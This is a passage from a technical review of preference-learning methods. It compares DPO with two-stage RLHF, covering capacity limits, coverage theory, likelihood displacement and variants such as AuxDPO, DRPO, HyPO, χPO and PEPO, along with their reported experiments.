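| DPO, only responses 1 and 2 compared | −0.050 | 2.017 | 2.009 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three pairs | −0.043 | 2.014 | 2.008 |
| Two-stage RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 2.018 | 2.009 |

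With equal numbers of comparisons, DPO comes close to the RLHF solution. When only responses 2 and 3 are compared, DPO moves the policy in the right direction but about four times too far. Expected reward rises, but the objective falls below the reference model's score because the KL penalty is larger than the gain in reward.

A less extreme imbalance can also reverse the outcome. In one of Gopalan and colleagues' runs, which matches β = 1, the dataset had 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of every other pair. DPO gave θ = 0.40, and expected reward fell from 2 to 1.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, θ was −0.43 and expected reward rose to 2.17. On the unbalanced dataset, IPO also moved θ in the wrong direction, but only to 0.10, so expected reward fell less than with DPO.

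The calculation assumes the correct preference probabilities, an exact minimum of the loss and a reference model that produces each response a third of the time. The disagreement therefore does not come from noisy estimates, missing responses or failed optimisation.

Two-stage RLHF cannot lower expected reward in this way if its reward model is exact. The reference model is one of the available policies, and its KL penalty is zero. Any policy that matches or beats it on the objective must therefore have at least as high an expected reward.

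That guarantee depends on the reward model being less restricted than the policy. If the reward model also had to score response 3 halfway between the other two, and was trained mostly on comparisons of responses 1 and 3, it would fit the same misleading reward as DPO. PPO would then lower expected reward to 1.97. Gopalan and colleagues' example therefore belongs in Shi and colleagues' second row, in which only the policy is too weak.

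### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, that aims for the RLHF solution without training a separate reward model. It relies on an approximation for large β, when the best policy stays close to the reference model. In that case, the best parameters are approximately

θ* = θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ g,

where θ₀ stands for the reference model's parameters and g is the gradient of expected reward at that point. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy's output distribution changes with its parameters. In the three-response example, g is −1/3 and F is 2/3, so θ* is −1/(2β), or −0.05 at β = 10.

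The true reward affects this solution only through g, so two rewards with the same gradient lead to the same policy, even if they imply different probabilities that one response beats another. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of responses 1 and 2 does not change g, because the policy can only move probability from one of them to the other.

AuxDPO uses this freedom to fit preferences that the policy cannot express. It adds an offset δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset and trains the offsets together with the policy. The offsets must satisfy

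E[δ(x, y) ∇log π₀(y | x)] = 0,

where the average is over responses from the reference model. This condition prevents them from changing g.

Relative to response 3, the true rewards in the example are 1, 2 and 0. They are the sum of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which the offsets can absorb. The policy and offsets together fit every preference probability exactly, so the mix of comparisons no longer affects the solution. The policy's part of the sum requires βθ = −0.5, which gives the approximate RLHF solution.

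In Gopalan and colleagues' runs at β = 1, AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 with both the balanced and the unbalanced dataset, for an expected reward of 2.20. As intended, the number of comparisons did not affect the result. But β = 1 is too small for the approximation to be accurate here. The exact RLHF solution is about θ = −1.0, with an expected reward of 2.42, so AuxDPO moved θ only about half as far as it should have.

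Large networks raise another difficulty for AuxDPO. The condition on the offsets is an average over all possible responses, but training can only estimate it from the responses in a batch. When a model has billions of parameters and a batch has a handful of responses, the gradients of those responses will usually be linearly independent. Only zero offsets then satisfy the estimated condition exactly, which would reduce AuxDPO to DPO. Gopalan and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a penalty and add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The theoretical guarantee does not cover this version.

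The results on language models are nevertheless favourable to AuxDPO. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, then measured how often each model scored the preferred response above the rejected one on two benchmarks, RewardBench 2, which tests reward models, and MMLU-Pro, which contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. AuxDPO did better than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data, although IPO did better than both in one of them.

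They also had Llama-3.1-8B generate answers to the MMLU-Pro questions.

| Training data | Untrained model | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| Questions from MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered the model's accuracy in several subjects. In history, for example, accuracy was 38.1% before training, 32.6% with DPO and 47.4% with AuxDPO.

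In the most direct test of capacity, Gopalan and colleagues varied the number of trainable parameters. They trained the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the layers, and in some runs only the last layer or a small low-rank adapter. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was especially large when only the last layer or the adapter was trained, as one would expect if AuxDPO corrects for limited capacity. But none of these language-model comparisons included a policy trained by two-stage RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO comes closer to the RLHF solution or helps for some other reason.

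AuxDPO also uses more memory than DPO. In the runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, most GPUs used about 82 GiB each with AuxDPO and 29 GiB with DPO.

### Errors in the reference model

A method can also go wrong because the developer supplies the wrong reference model. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) considers datasets whose responses come from a distribution the developer does not know exactly, for instance because several models wrote them. The developer then has to use an estimate of the true reference model.

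They derive upper bounds on how much expected reward each method loses compared with the best policy. The bounds assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the model being trained can represent the best policy, so they do not apply to the weak policies discussed above. Apart from terms that depend on β and the amount of data, PPO's bound grows with the error in the learned reward, while DPO's grows with the relative error in the reference model's probabilities.

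The contrast is less sharp in the exact solutions. In the earlier example of responses A, B and C, replacing the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with one third each changes DPO's solution at β = 1 from 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05 to 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. PPO reaches the same wrong policy if its KL penalty uses the same wrong reference model. The bounds differ because PPO can reduce the reference model's influence by lowering β, whereas in DPO's bound a lower β magnifies the error from limited data.

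Xu, Ye and colleagues' method, doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), combines a model of the judges' preferences with the estimated reference model. It maximises the chance that the policy's response beats one from the reference model, minus a KL penalty. To estimate that chance, it adds a correction based on the recorded verdicts to the preference model's prediction. The correction multiplies each prediction error by π/π₀ to adjust for the difference between the dataset's responses and the current policy's.

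If the preference model is right, the prediction errors average to zero whatever the weights. If the reference model is right, the weighted errors cancel the preference model's bias. DRPO's bound therefore contains the product of the two errors instead of either one alone. For example, two errors of 0.1 contribute on the order of 0.01.

Xu, Ye and colleagues found support for this property in a test on film reviews. They estimated how often a DPO-trained policy would beat its reference model, where the true rate was 68.1%. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference model with one that had not been fine-tuned, or both. Across 500 simulations, the estimates became accurate with enough data if at least one of the two models was correct. When both were wrong, the error stayed large and barely shrank beyond 800 samples.

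On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4o rated DRPO's output above PPO's and DPO's. The reference model was trained on a filtered part of the data, and Xu, Ye and colleagues suggest this weakened DPO. That is plausible, but DRPO also differs from DPO in its objective and its use of fresh samples, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. On conversations with an AI assistant, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat PPO 57% of the time and performed about as well as DPO.

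## What a fixed set of preference pairs leaves undetermined

The DPO loss constrains only the relative probabilities of the two outputs in each preference pair. It places no condition on outputs that never appear in a pair, so training can move probability to them. This can happen even when the policy can represent any distribution, so it is a separate problem from limited capacity.

### A response that no judge compared

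In the earlier three-response example, A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Suppose judges compare only A and B, and prefer B 73% of the time. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when B's implicit reward is 1 higher than A's, which happens when the policy produces B about 1.63 times as often as A. The comparisons don't include C, so it can have any probability below 1. All three policies in the table have the same DPO loss, 0.58.

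| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.53 | 0.21 | 1.33 |
| C unchanged | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Mostly C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 1.16 | −1.00 |

The optimiser and the network's structure determine which of these policies DPO reaches. If each response has its own logit, plain gradient descent raises B's logit by 0.5, lowers A's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged, which gives a policy close to the second row. In a real network all responses share the same parameters, so an update that favours B over A also changes the probability of C, and the pairs do not correct that change.

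Two-stage RLHF starts from the same incomplete data. Its reward model learns to score B one point above A, but gets no information about C. During PPO, however, the policy samples C about a fifth of the time at first, and it incurs a KL penalty if C becomes more likely than under the reference model. PPO would produce the policy in the last row only if the reward model scored C at about 5.1, against 2 for B. Developers can look for such scores and cap them.

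### Early evidence from Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues gave an extreme case in 2024. Their reference model produces two responses half the time each and never produces a third. The dataset has one pair, in which the first response beat the second. If the policy gives these responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

log(1 + (b/a)^β),

which is lowest when b is zero, whatever the value of a. A policy that produces the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has the lowest possible loss. PPO cannot reach this policy because the KL penalty would be infinite. The construction relies on a unanimous verdict and on a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model's softmax function never gives.

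Xu and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in a test with small neural networks, eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the preference pairs. The reward model also gave high scores to some missing responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

They then trained Llama 2 7B on preference pairs from SafeRLHF. The starting model had learned from a different dataset, Alpaca, and gave safe answers 41.6% of the time.

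| Training | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| PPO | 99.5% |
| DPO | 55.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses were unsafe | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs in which both were safe | 95.8% |

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's poor first result to the mismatch between the model's own responses and those in the dataset. The extra fine-tuning reduced this mismatch, but it also taught the model safe answers directly, so the gain cannot be attributed to the smaller mismatch alone. Removing the pairs with two safe responses made the model safer but much less helpful. DPO exceeded 99% after two rounds of training on the model's own responses, labelled by a reward model.

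### Global coverage and KL-ball coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song and colleagues turned these observations into theorems about coverage. They assume that the responses in the pairs come from the reference model. Global coverage means that some number C_glo satisfies

π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≤ C_glo

for every policy, prompt and response. If the policy can be any distribution, one possible policy always gives the response y, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. In the three-response example C_glo is 5. For the 100-token responses counted earlier it is at least about 10⁴⁷⁰, because that many probabilities have to sum to 1.

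Coverage within a KL ball is a weaker condition that bounds the same ratio only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most K. This bound, C_K, is never larger than C_glo and can be much smaller.

Let J be the KL-regularised objective with the true reward, and let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit reward after subtraction of a constant for each prompt. Song and colleagues proved that

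J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O(C_glo √ε)

and

J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) = O(C_K √ε), with K = 2R/β,

where O(…) means "at most a constant times" and every score from the reward model lies between −R and R. The value of K follows from the formula for the best policy, in which log(π/π₀) equals the score divided by β, minus log Z. Neither term can exceed R/β in size. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the policy stays within 20 nats of the reference model.

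DPO has no such limit. In the counterexample, the reference model produces responses 1 and 2 but never response 3. The best policy π* therefore also gives response 3 zero probability. Now define a policy π by

π(1) = π*(1) e^(−√ε/β) and π(2) = π*(2) e^(−√ε/β).

The policy's implicit rewards for the first two responses are both too low by √ε, so their average squared error is ε. The difference between them is still correct, and the DPO loss is at its minimum. But the two probabilities no longer sum to 1, and the remainder, 1 − e^(−√ε/β), goes to response 3. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the implicit rewards gives response 3 a probability of about 10%. Since the reference model never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is −∞.

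A real reference model would make the divergence large but finite. If it gave response 3 a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, that response alone would contribute about 8.5 nats. The proof also shows only that such a policy is consistent with an accurate implicit reward. Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO would output it.

The comparison also depends on treating the two learned rewards differently. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the same counterexample would apply to RLHF if the reward model could give response 3 an unlimited score. They rule this out because developers routinely clip or normalise scores, whereas the implicit reward β log(π/π₀) has no natural upper limit. They also prove a similar negative result for IPO.

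### Hybrid preference optimisation

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds the missing penalty to DPO. Its loss is

L_HyPO(π) = L_DPO(π) + λ KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term of HyPO's objective uses the fixed preference pairs. HyPO estimates the second from responses the policy generates during training, by comparing their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. These responses need no labels, so HyPO requires neither a reward model nor a value network.

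| Test | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia: GPT-4 win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Same model: KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia: GPT-4 win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Same model: KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct: length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 28.4% | 30.7% |

The summarisation results support the theory, because an explicit penalty reduced the divergence and the summaries improved. The chat result is harder to interpret, since HyPO's runs also included a penalty for long answers. Generating responses also slowed training. One pass over the chat data took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO on the same eight GPUs. HyPO's win rates on summaries were still below those reported for PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that an explicit reward model may generalise better.

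### Why preferred responses can become less likely

In the "mostly C" policy above, the probability of B falls from 0.3 to 0.06, even though B is the preferred response in most of the pairs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. If the log-probability of the preferred response drops by 5 and that of the rejected response drops by 15, the gap between them still grows by 10.

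If each response has its own logit, a gradient step on a single pair always makes the preferred response more likely. This may not hold in a language model, because its tokens share parameters. The model summarises the text so far in a vector called a hidden embedding, and a token's logit is the inner product of this vector and the token's own vector, called its unembedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points the same way.

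Suppose the unembeddings of "No", "Never" and "Yes" are (−2, 0), (−3, 1) and (2, 0), and a judge prefers "No" to "Never". The update then points along (−2, 0) − (−3, 1) = (1, −1), and a step of this size changes the three logits by −2, −4 and +2 respectively. The logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. This happens because the negative meaning shared by "No" and "Never" cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining direction points towards "Yes".

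Razin and colleagues observed the same effect in real models. They used DPO on one prompt at a time to train three models to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03. The second drop was harmless because the probability went mainly to versions of "Yes" with different capitalisation or spacing.

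For longer responses, they measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the preferred and rejected responses,

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²,

where the first term is an inner product and the second is a squared length. A higher score means that the responses are more alike from the model's point of view. In tests on sets of 512 pairs, preferred responses lost the most probability in the sets with the highest scores, and became more likely in those with the lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

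Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, labelled refusals as preferable, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of refusals and raised that of answers that complied. The model had written these answers itself, so using a model's own outputs does not prevent displacement if the answers in each pair are too similar. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more effectively than adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers.

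Once a response starts to lose probability, DPO may not reverse the fall. In one set of experiments, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that, of the preferred responses that became less likely during DPO's first pass over the data, 99.63% fell again in each of the next three passes. The share was 4.21% with the paper's alternative loss, SquaredPO, which regularises a preferred response more strongly as its probability falls.

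### When the fall is harmless

A fall in a response's probability matters only if the responses that gain probability are worse. Two differently worded summaries may be equally good, so shifting some probability from one to the other does no damage. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies have found that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning. This may be because correct answers to a mathematics problem are much rarer than good summaries.

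A fall in the probability of a preferred response can be desirable. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and judges compare only the first two. If the model has learned a feature of the text that tracks the reward, it can correctly assign the third response a higher reward than the other two. At β = 1, the best policy then gives the responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The second response's probability falls from one third to 0.24, although judges usually preferred it to the first, because the third response is better.

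Song and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and comparisons among only half of them. With both DPO and online reinforcement learning, the preferred responses became less likely and the best response, which was not in the data, became more likely. When they repeated the DPO experiment with unrelated responses, DPO still raised the average probability of those outside the data, but the comparisons contained no information about which of those were good.

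Some decline also follows from how developers prepare the reference model. If its own outputs have the same distribution as the preferred responses, their average log-ratio is

E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] = −KL(π₀ ‖ π),

which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument of this kind, which concludes that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. Song and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic, because it is more natural for the reference model to write both responses in each pair. The equation then applies to the average over all responses, so the preferred ones can still gain probability while the rejected ones lose it.

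### What PPO still suffers from

PPO can still over-optimise its reward, because the reward model is trained on the same limited comparisons. The KL penalty limits the average divergence from the reference model, but it can still let a rare response become far more common. For example, a policy only 2 nats from the reference model can produce a response 10% of the time even if the reference model produces it hundreds of millions of times less often. Song and colleagues therefore conjecture that good coverage of the best policy alone is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty.

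*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this weakness affects PPO and DPO equally. The version below has 100 preference pairs, with responses drawn from the reference model.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
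| Other | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

There is about a 13% chance that neither the good nor the bad response appears in any pair. The data then fit both reward functions equally well, and training may select the mistaken one. At β = 0.05, the best policy for the mistaken reward gives the bad response 99.5% of the time, so the true average reward is about 0.002. DPO and a fully optimised PPO run would both produce this policy. Raising β to 0.2 cuts the bad response's share to 10% and increases the true average reward to 0.42, but leaves 7% of the probability on other worthless responses.

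### Chi-squared preference optimisation

A pessimistic method assumes that a response may be bad if the data say little about it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues add this caution to DPO through a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = ½ E[(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) − 1)²],

where the average is over responses from the reference model. It grows with the square of the probability ratio, so it punishes large ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence does. It also limits how much a reward model's error can increase when the policy moves away from the reference model's responses.

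Their method, χPO, penalises both divergences. With z = π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), it replaces the implicit reward β log z in the DPO loss with

β(z + log z),

and clips the difference between the two responses' rewards. Under KL regularisation, the best policy's ratio can grow exponentially with reward/β. With the new term it grows only about linearly. In the example above, with the same mistaken reward and β = 0.05, the bad response becomes about ten times as likely as under the reference model. Its probability is then only 5%, the safe response has 95%, and the true average reward is 0.47.

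The theoretical guarantee depends on the coverage of a single comparison policy,

C^π = E[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where the average is over that policy's own responses. A policy that always gives the safe response has a coverage number of 2, while one that always gives the good response has 200. With enough data, χPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy with a low number, such as "always safe". It may not find the good response, which the data hardly cover. DPO's guarantees depend instead on the worst-covered policy available, even when a developer only wants to match a well-covered one.

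The proof assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the dataset and that the network can represent the best policy under the new penalty. Choosing the ideal β also requires knowing the comparison policy's coverage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that the same penalty gives strong guarantees for two-stage RLHF, so developers could also use it to make PPO more cautious.

### Pessimism through an ensemble

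Many preference datasets contain responses from other models, whose probabilities the developer cannot calculate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO). PEPO splits the preference pairs into separate parts and trains a small adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The combined policy adjusts the probabilities from each member of the ensemble by an amount that depends on the member and the prompt, takes the lowest adjusted probability for each response, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

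Suppose three members give one response probabilities of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.1, and another response 0.3, 0.35 and 0.3. Ignoring the adjustment, the minimums are 0.05 and 0.3, so the combined policy strongly favours the second response, which has similar probabilities across the members. A response that gained probability by accident in one member is unlikely to have gained it in all of them. But the members start from the same model, so they could still share some mistakes.

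PEPO's guarantee also depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy, and does not require knowing the distribution that produced the data. However, it applies only when the policy can be any distribution over a finite set of prompts and responses. Even with one prompt and three responses, the theorem requires 19 ensemble members for 95% confidence. In practice, Barla and colleagues used two or three members and approximated the combination token by token to save time.

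Models were trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from a mixture of other models, and their answers were compared with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes over the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. At each method's best point, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters won 76.1% of comparisons when trained with PEPO, 70.7% with χPO and 69.7% with DPO plus a supervised loss. For a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the win rates were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4% respectively. PEPO does not produce a single trained model, so developers cannot easily use its result as the starting point for further training.

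## When DPO needs many preference pairs

DPO can need more preference pairs than a reward model does, even if the pairs cover the relevant outputs and the network can represent the best policy. A reward model only has to score finished outputs, whereas DPO has to learn the token-level values that determine the best policy.

### The value of an unfinished response

The best policy's token probabilities follow from its formula for whole responses. Let s stand for a prompt and the tokens written so far, and define the value of s as

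V(s) = β log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)],

where the average is over the complete responses y that the reference model would write if it continued from s. A finished response has nothing left to average over, so its value is its reward. The value of the bare prompt, V(x), is β log Z(x).

The chance that the best policy writes token a next is the total probability of all responses that begin with s and a, divided by the total for all responses that begin with s. The partition function and the reference probability of reaching s appear in both totals and cancel, which leaves

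π*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) exp([V(s, a) − V(s)]/β).

These probabilities sum to 1 over the vocabulary, so

V(s) = β log Σ π₀(a | s) exp(V(s, a)/β).

This is the recursion given earlier for the token-level function q, with q for token a equal to V(s, a).

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same relation in the terms of reinforcement learning, where a Q-function gives the future reward that an action leads to. If the reward arrives only at the end of the response, the Q-function here is

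Q(s, a) = β log π₀(a | s) + V(s, a),

and the best policy is a softmax of Q/β. A language model also applies a softmax to its logits, so the logits multiplied by β are always the optimal Q-function for some reward. DPO adjusts this Q-function directly.

The loss that results is the ordinary DPO loss. If one takes the logarithm of the token formula and adds up the tokens of a response, the intermediate values cancel:

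Σ β log [π*(yₜ | sₜ) / π₀(yₜ | sₜ)] = r(x, y) − V(x).

V(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels too. Each preference pair therefore gives information about the totals for the two responses, but not directly about how each total divides among the tokens.

The earlier example of a good ending with a reward of 2 and a bad one with a reward of 0 can be extended to two opening tokens. Suppose the reference model opens with "Yes" or "Well" equally often, and goes on to the good ending 50% of the time after "Yes" and 10% of the time after "Well". At β = 1, the best policy has these implicit rewards:

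| Response | True reward | Opening token | Ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", good ending | 2 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| "Well", good ending | 2 | −0.58 | 1.51 | 0.93 |
| "Yes", bad ending | 0 | 0.36 | −1.43 | −1.07 |
| "Well", bad ending | 0 | −0.58 | −0.49 | −1.07 |

A reward model needs to learn only that good endings are worth 2 more than bad ones. The policy also has to raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.72 and adjust the probabilities of the endings differently after each opening.

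### Rates for linear models

Nika and colleagues calculated how the number of pairs affects each method in a simplified setting. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R features of the prompt and response, and the policy's logit for each whole response is a weighted sum of d_P features. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward and policy models are both realisable, and both methods optimise exactly. They measure error by how far the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the highest possible.

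With n preference pairs, and apart from a term that comes from the KL penalty itself, the shortfall is of the order of

√(d_R / n) for two-stage RLHF and d_P / (βn) for DPO.

DPO's rate falls faster as n grows but starts higher. Ignoring constants, the two rates are equal at n = d_P² / (β² d_R). The table gives their values for β = 0.1 and d_R = 100.

| Preference pairs | RLHF | DPO, d_P = 100 | DPO, d_P = 1,000 |
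|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The rates cross at 10,000 pairs if both dimensions are 100, and at 1,000,000 pairs if the policy has ten times as many dimensions as the reward. For comparison, *Preference Packing* (2026) lists three public preference datasets with about 12,700, 7,560 and 5,700 pairs.

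The crossing point also depends on β, which the developer cannot choose freely in DPO. A smaller β allows the policy to optimise the reward further, but it increases the error term d_P/(βn). Nika and colleagues find that the best compromise is a β of the order of √(d_P/n), which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 10,000 pairs. If the developer adjusts β this way as the dataset grows, DPO's error falls as √(d_P/n). The two rates then differ only if the dimensions differ, and DPO no longer overtakes RLHF on large datasets.

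DPO has an advantage in their analysis when the true reward is not realisable. Suppose the best weighted sum of features misses the true reward by up to ε. The bound for RLHF then gains a constant 2ε that no amount of data removes. The bound for DPO gains the smaller of 2ε and a term proportional to

β KL(π_θ* ‖ π*),

where π_θ* is the best policy that the network can represent. If this divergence stays bounded, a developer can make the term vanish by lowering β in proportion to 1/√n. That condition may be hard to meet, because lowering β also makes π* more extreme and possibly harder to represent.

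Nika and colleagues extended their analysis to tasks that involve a sequence of decisions. They argue that in such tasks the reward is likely to have far fewer dimensions than the policy, which would favour RLHF.

### What the rates leave out

The crossing points above are not forecasts for language models, because the rates omit constants and factors for how evenly the pairs cover the features, and the DPO result holds only above a minimum number of pairs, which rises as β falls. Nobody knows the right values of d_P and d_R for a large network. The number of parameters is a poor substitute, since developers routinely train models with billions of parameters on a few thousand pairs.

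The rates can also differ when both methods need the same number of pairs. Shi and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of features of the whole response, and the policy multiplies the reference probabilities by the exponential of a sum of the same features, both methods have to estimate the same weights. They then need the same number of pairs, because the equivalence theorems for matching models hold for any dataset. Nika and colleagues' rates still differ when d_R = d_P, so the crossing at 10,000 pairs is between two worst-case guarantees and need not correspond to any real difference in performance.

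### A task with a sparse reward

Shi and colleagues found a real difference only when they took the order of the tokens into account. In their task, a model writes two tokens, each described by d features. The reward depends on only k features of the first token and one feature of the two tokens together. The reward model and the policy have the same number of parameters, and each can represent its target exactly.

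The reward model's weights for the first token are sparse, meaning that all but k of them are zero. The policy's weights are not, because the first token also affects how good the second is likely to be. In this construction, that effect involves all d features. The best first-token weights for the policy are therefore

policy weights = sparse reward weights + dense value weights.

A method that favours zero weights can estimate a sparse set of weights from relatively few examples. Shi and colleagues use an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss. They prove that the average squared error of the estimated reward gaps is at most of the order of √(k log d / n) for the reward model and at least of the order of d/n for DPO.

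With d = 10,000 and k = 10, and ignoring constants, the bounds are:

| Preference pairs | Reward learning, at most | DPO, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1,100,000 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The bounds guarantee that the reward model has a lower error than DPO only when there are fewer than roughly a million pairs. Above that number, the lower bound on DPO's error is below the upper bound on the reward model's error, so the theorem does not establish which is more accurate. The proof also requires at least on the order of d pairs, so it does not cover very small datasets.

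The separation between RLHF and DPO ends at fewer pairs when it is measured by the quality of the final policy. RLHF's shortfall on the KL-regularised objective is at most on the order of (k log d / n)^(1/4), and DPO's is at least on the order of d/n. These bounds meet at about 48,000 pairs if we also ignore the factors that depend on the geometry of the data.

The task favours the reward model, which receives the correct weights for the second token in advance and has an ℓ1 penalty suited to the sparse true reward. The dense value weights depend only on the reference model and on features given to both methods, so a learner could in principle calculate them and estimate only the sparse part from the preferences. RLHF calculates the dense part in its second stage, when it optimises the policy, while DPO has to estimate the sum of both parts from the preference pairs. The theorem identifies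 one way DPO can waste data, but it does not show how often real preferences have this structure.

Shi and colleagues also ran a small test on GPT-2 Large. They trained a DPO model and an explicit reward model on the same 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The labels marked either the better or the safer answer. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward with both types of label. This agrees with the theory, although the test compared the learned rewards and not the responses the resulting policies would produce.

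### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained some policies with DPO on the human preference pairs. For others, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from a policy, scored them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair for DPO. Both procedures used the same loss and hyperparameters, so only the training pairs differed, but this also means that no policy was trained with PPO.

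GPT-4o preferred the summaries from the two-stage procedure. Their win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across the numbers of human preference pairs the researchers tested. A round of training with the reward model also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues considered five existing explanations. One is that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves. However, a reward model's labels on those samples cannot add information about human preferences.

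Another explanation is that DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model when the pairs have poor coverage. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it, because all their runs used the same form of regularisation and because adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, did not close the gap completely.

The new samples might instead make optimisation easier, even if they add no information. To test this, the researchers generated and scored summaries for additional prompts. This nearly tripled the policy's training data but barely changed the win rate.

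The human comparisons involved summaries from many policies, and reward models may also make better use of such varied data. Swamy and colleagues therefore built a narrower dataset in which the starting model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Training with a reward model still improved the DPO policy, but when applied to the starting model, it only roughly matched ordinary DPO. In that case the fixed pairs already came from the model being trained, so coverage remains a possible explanation.

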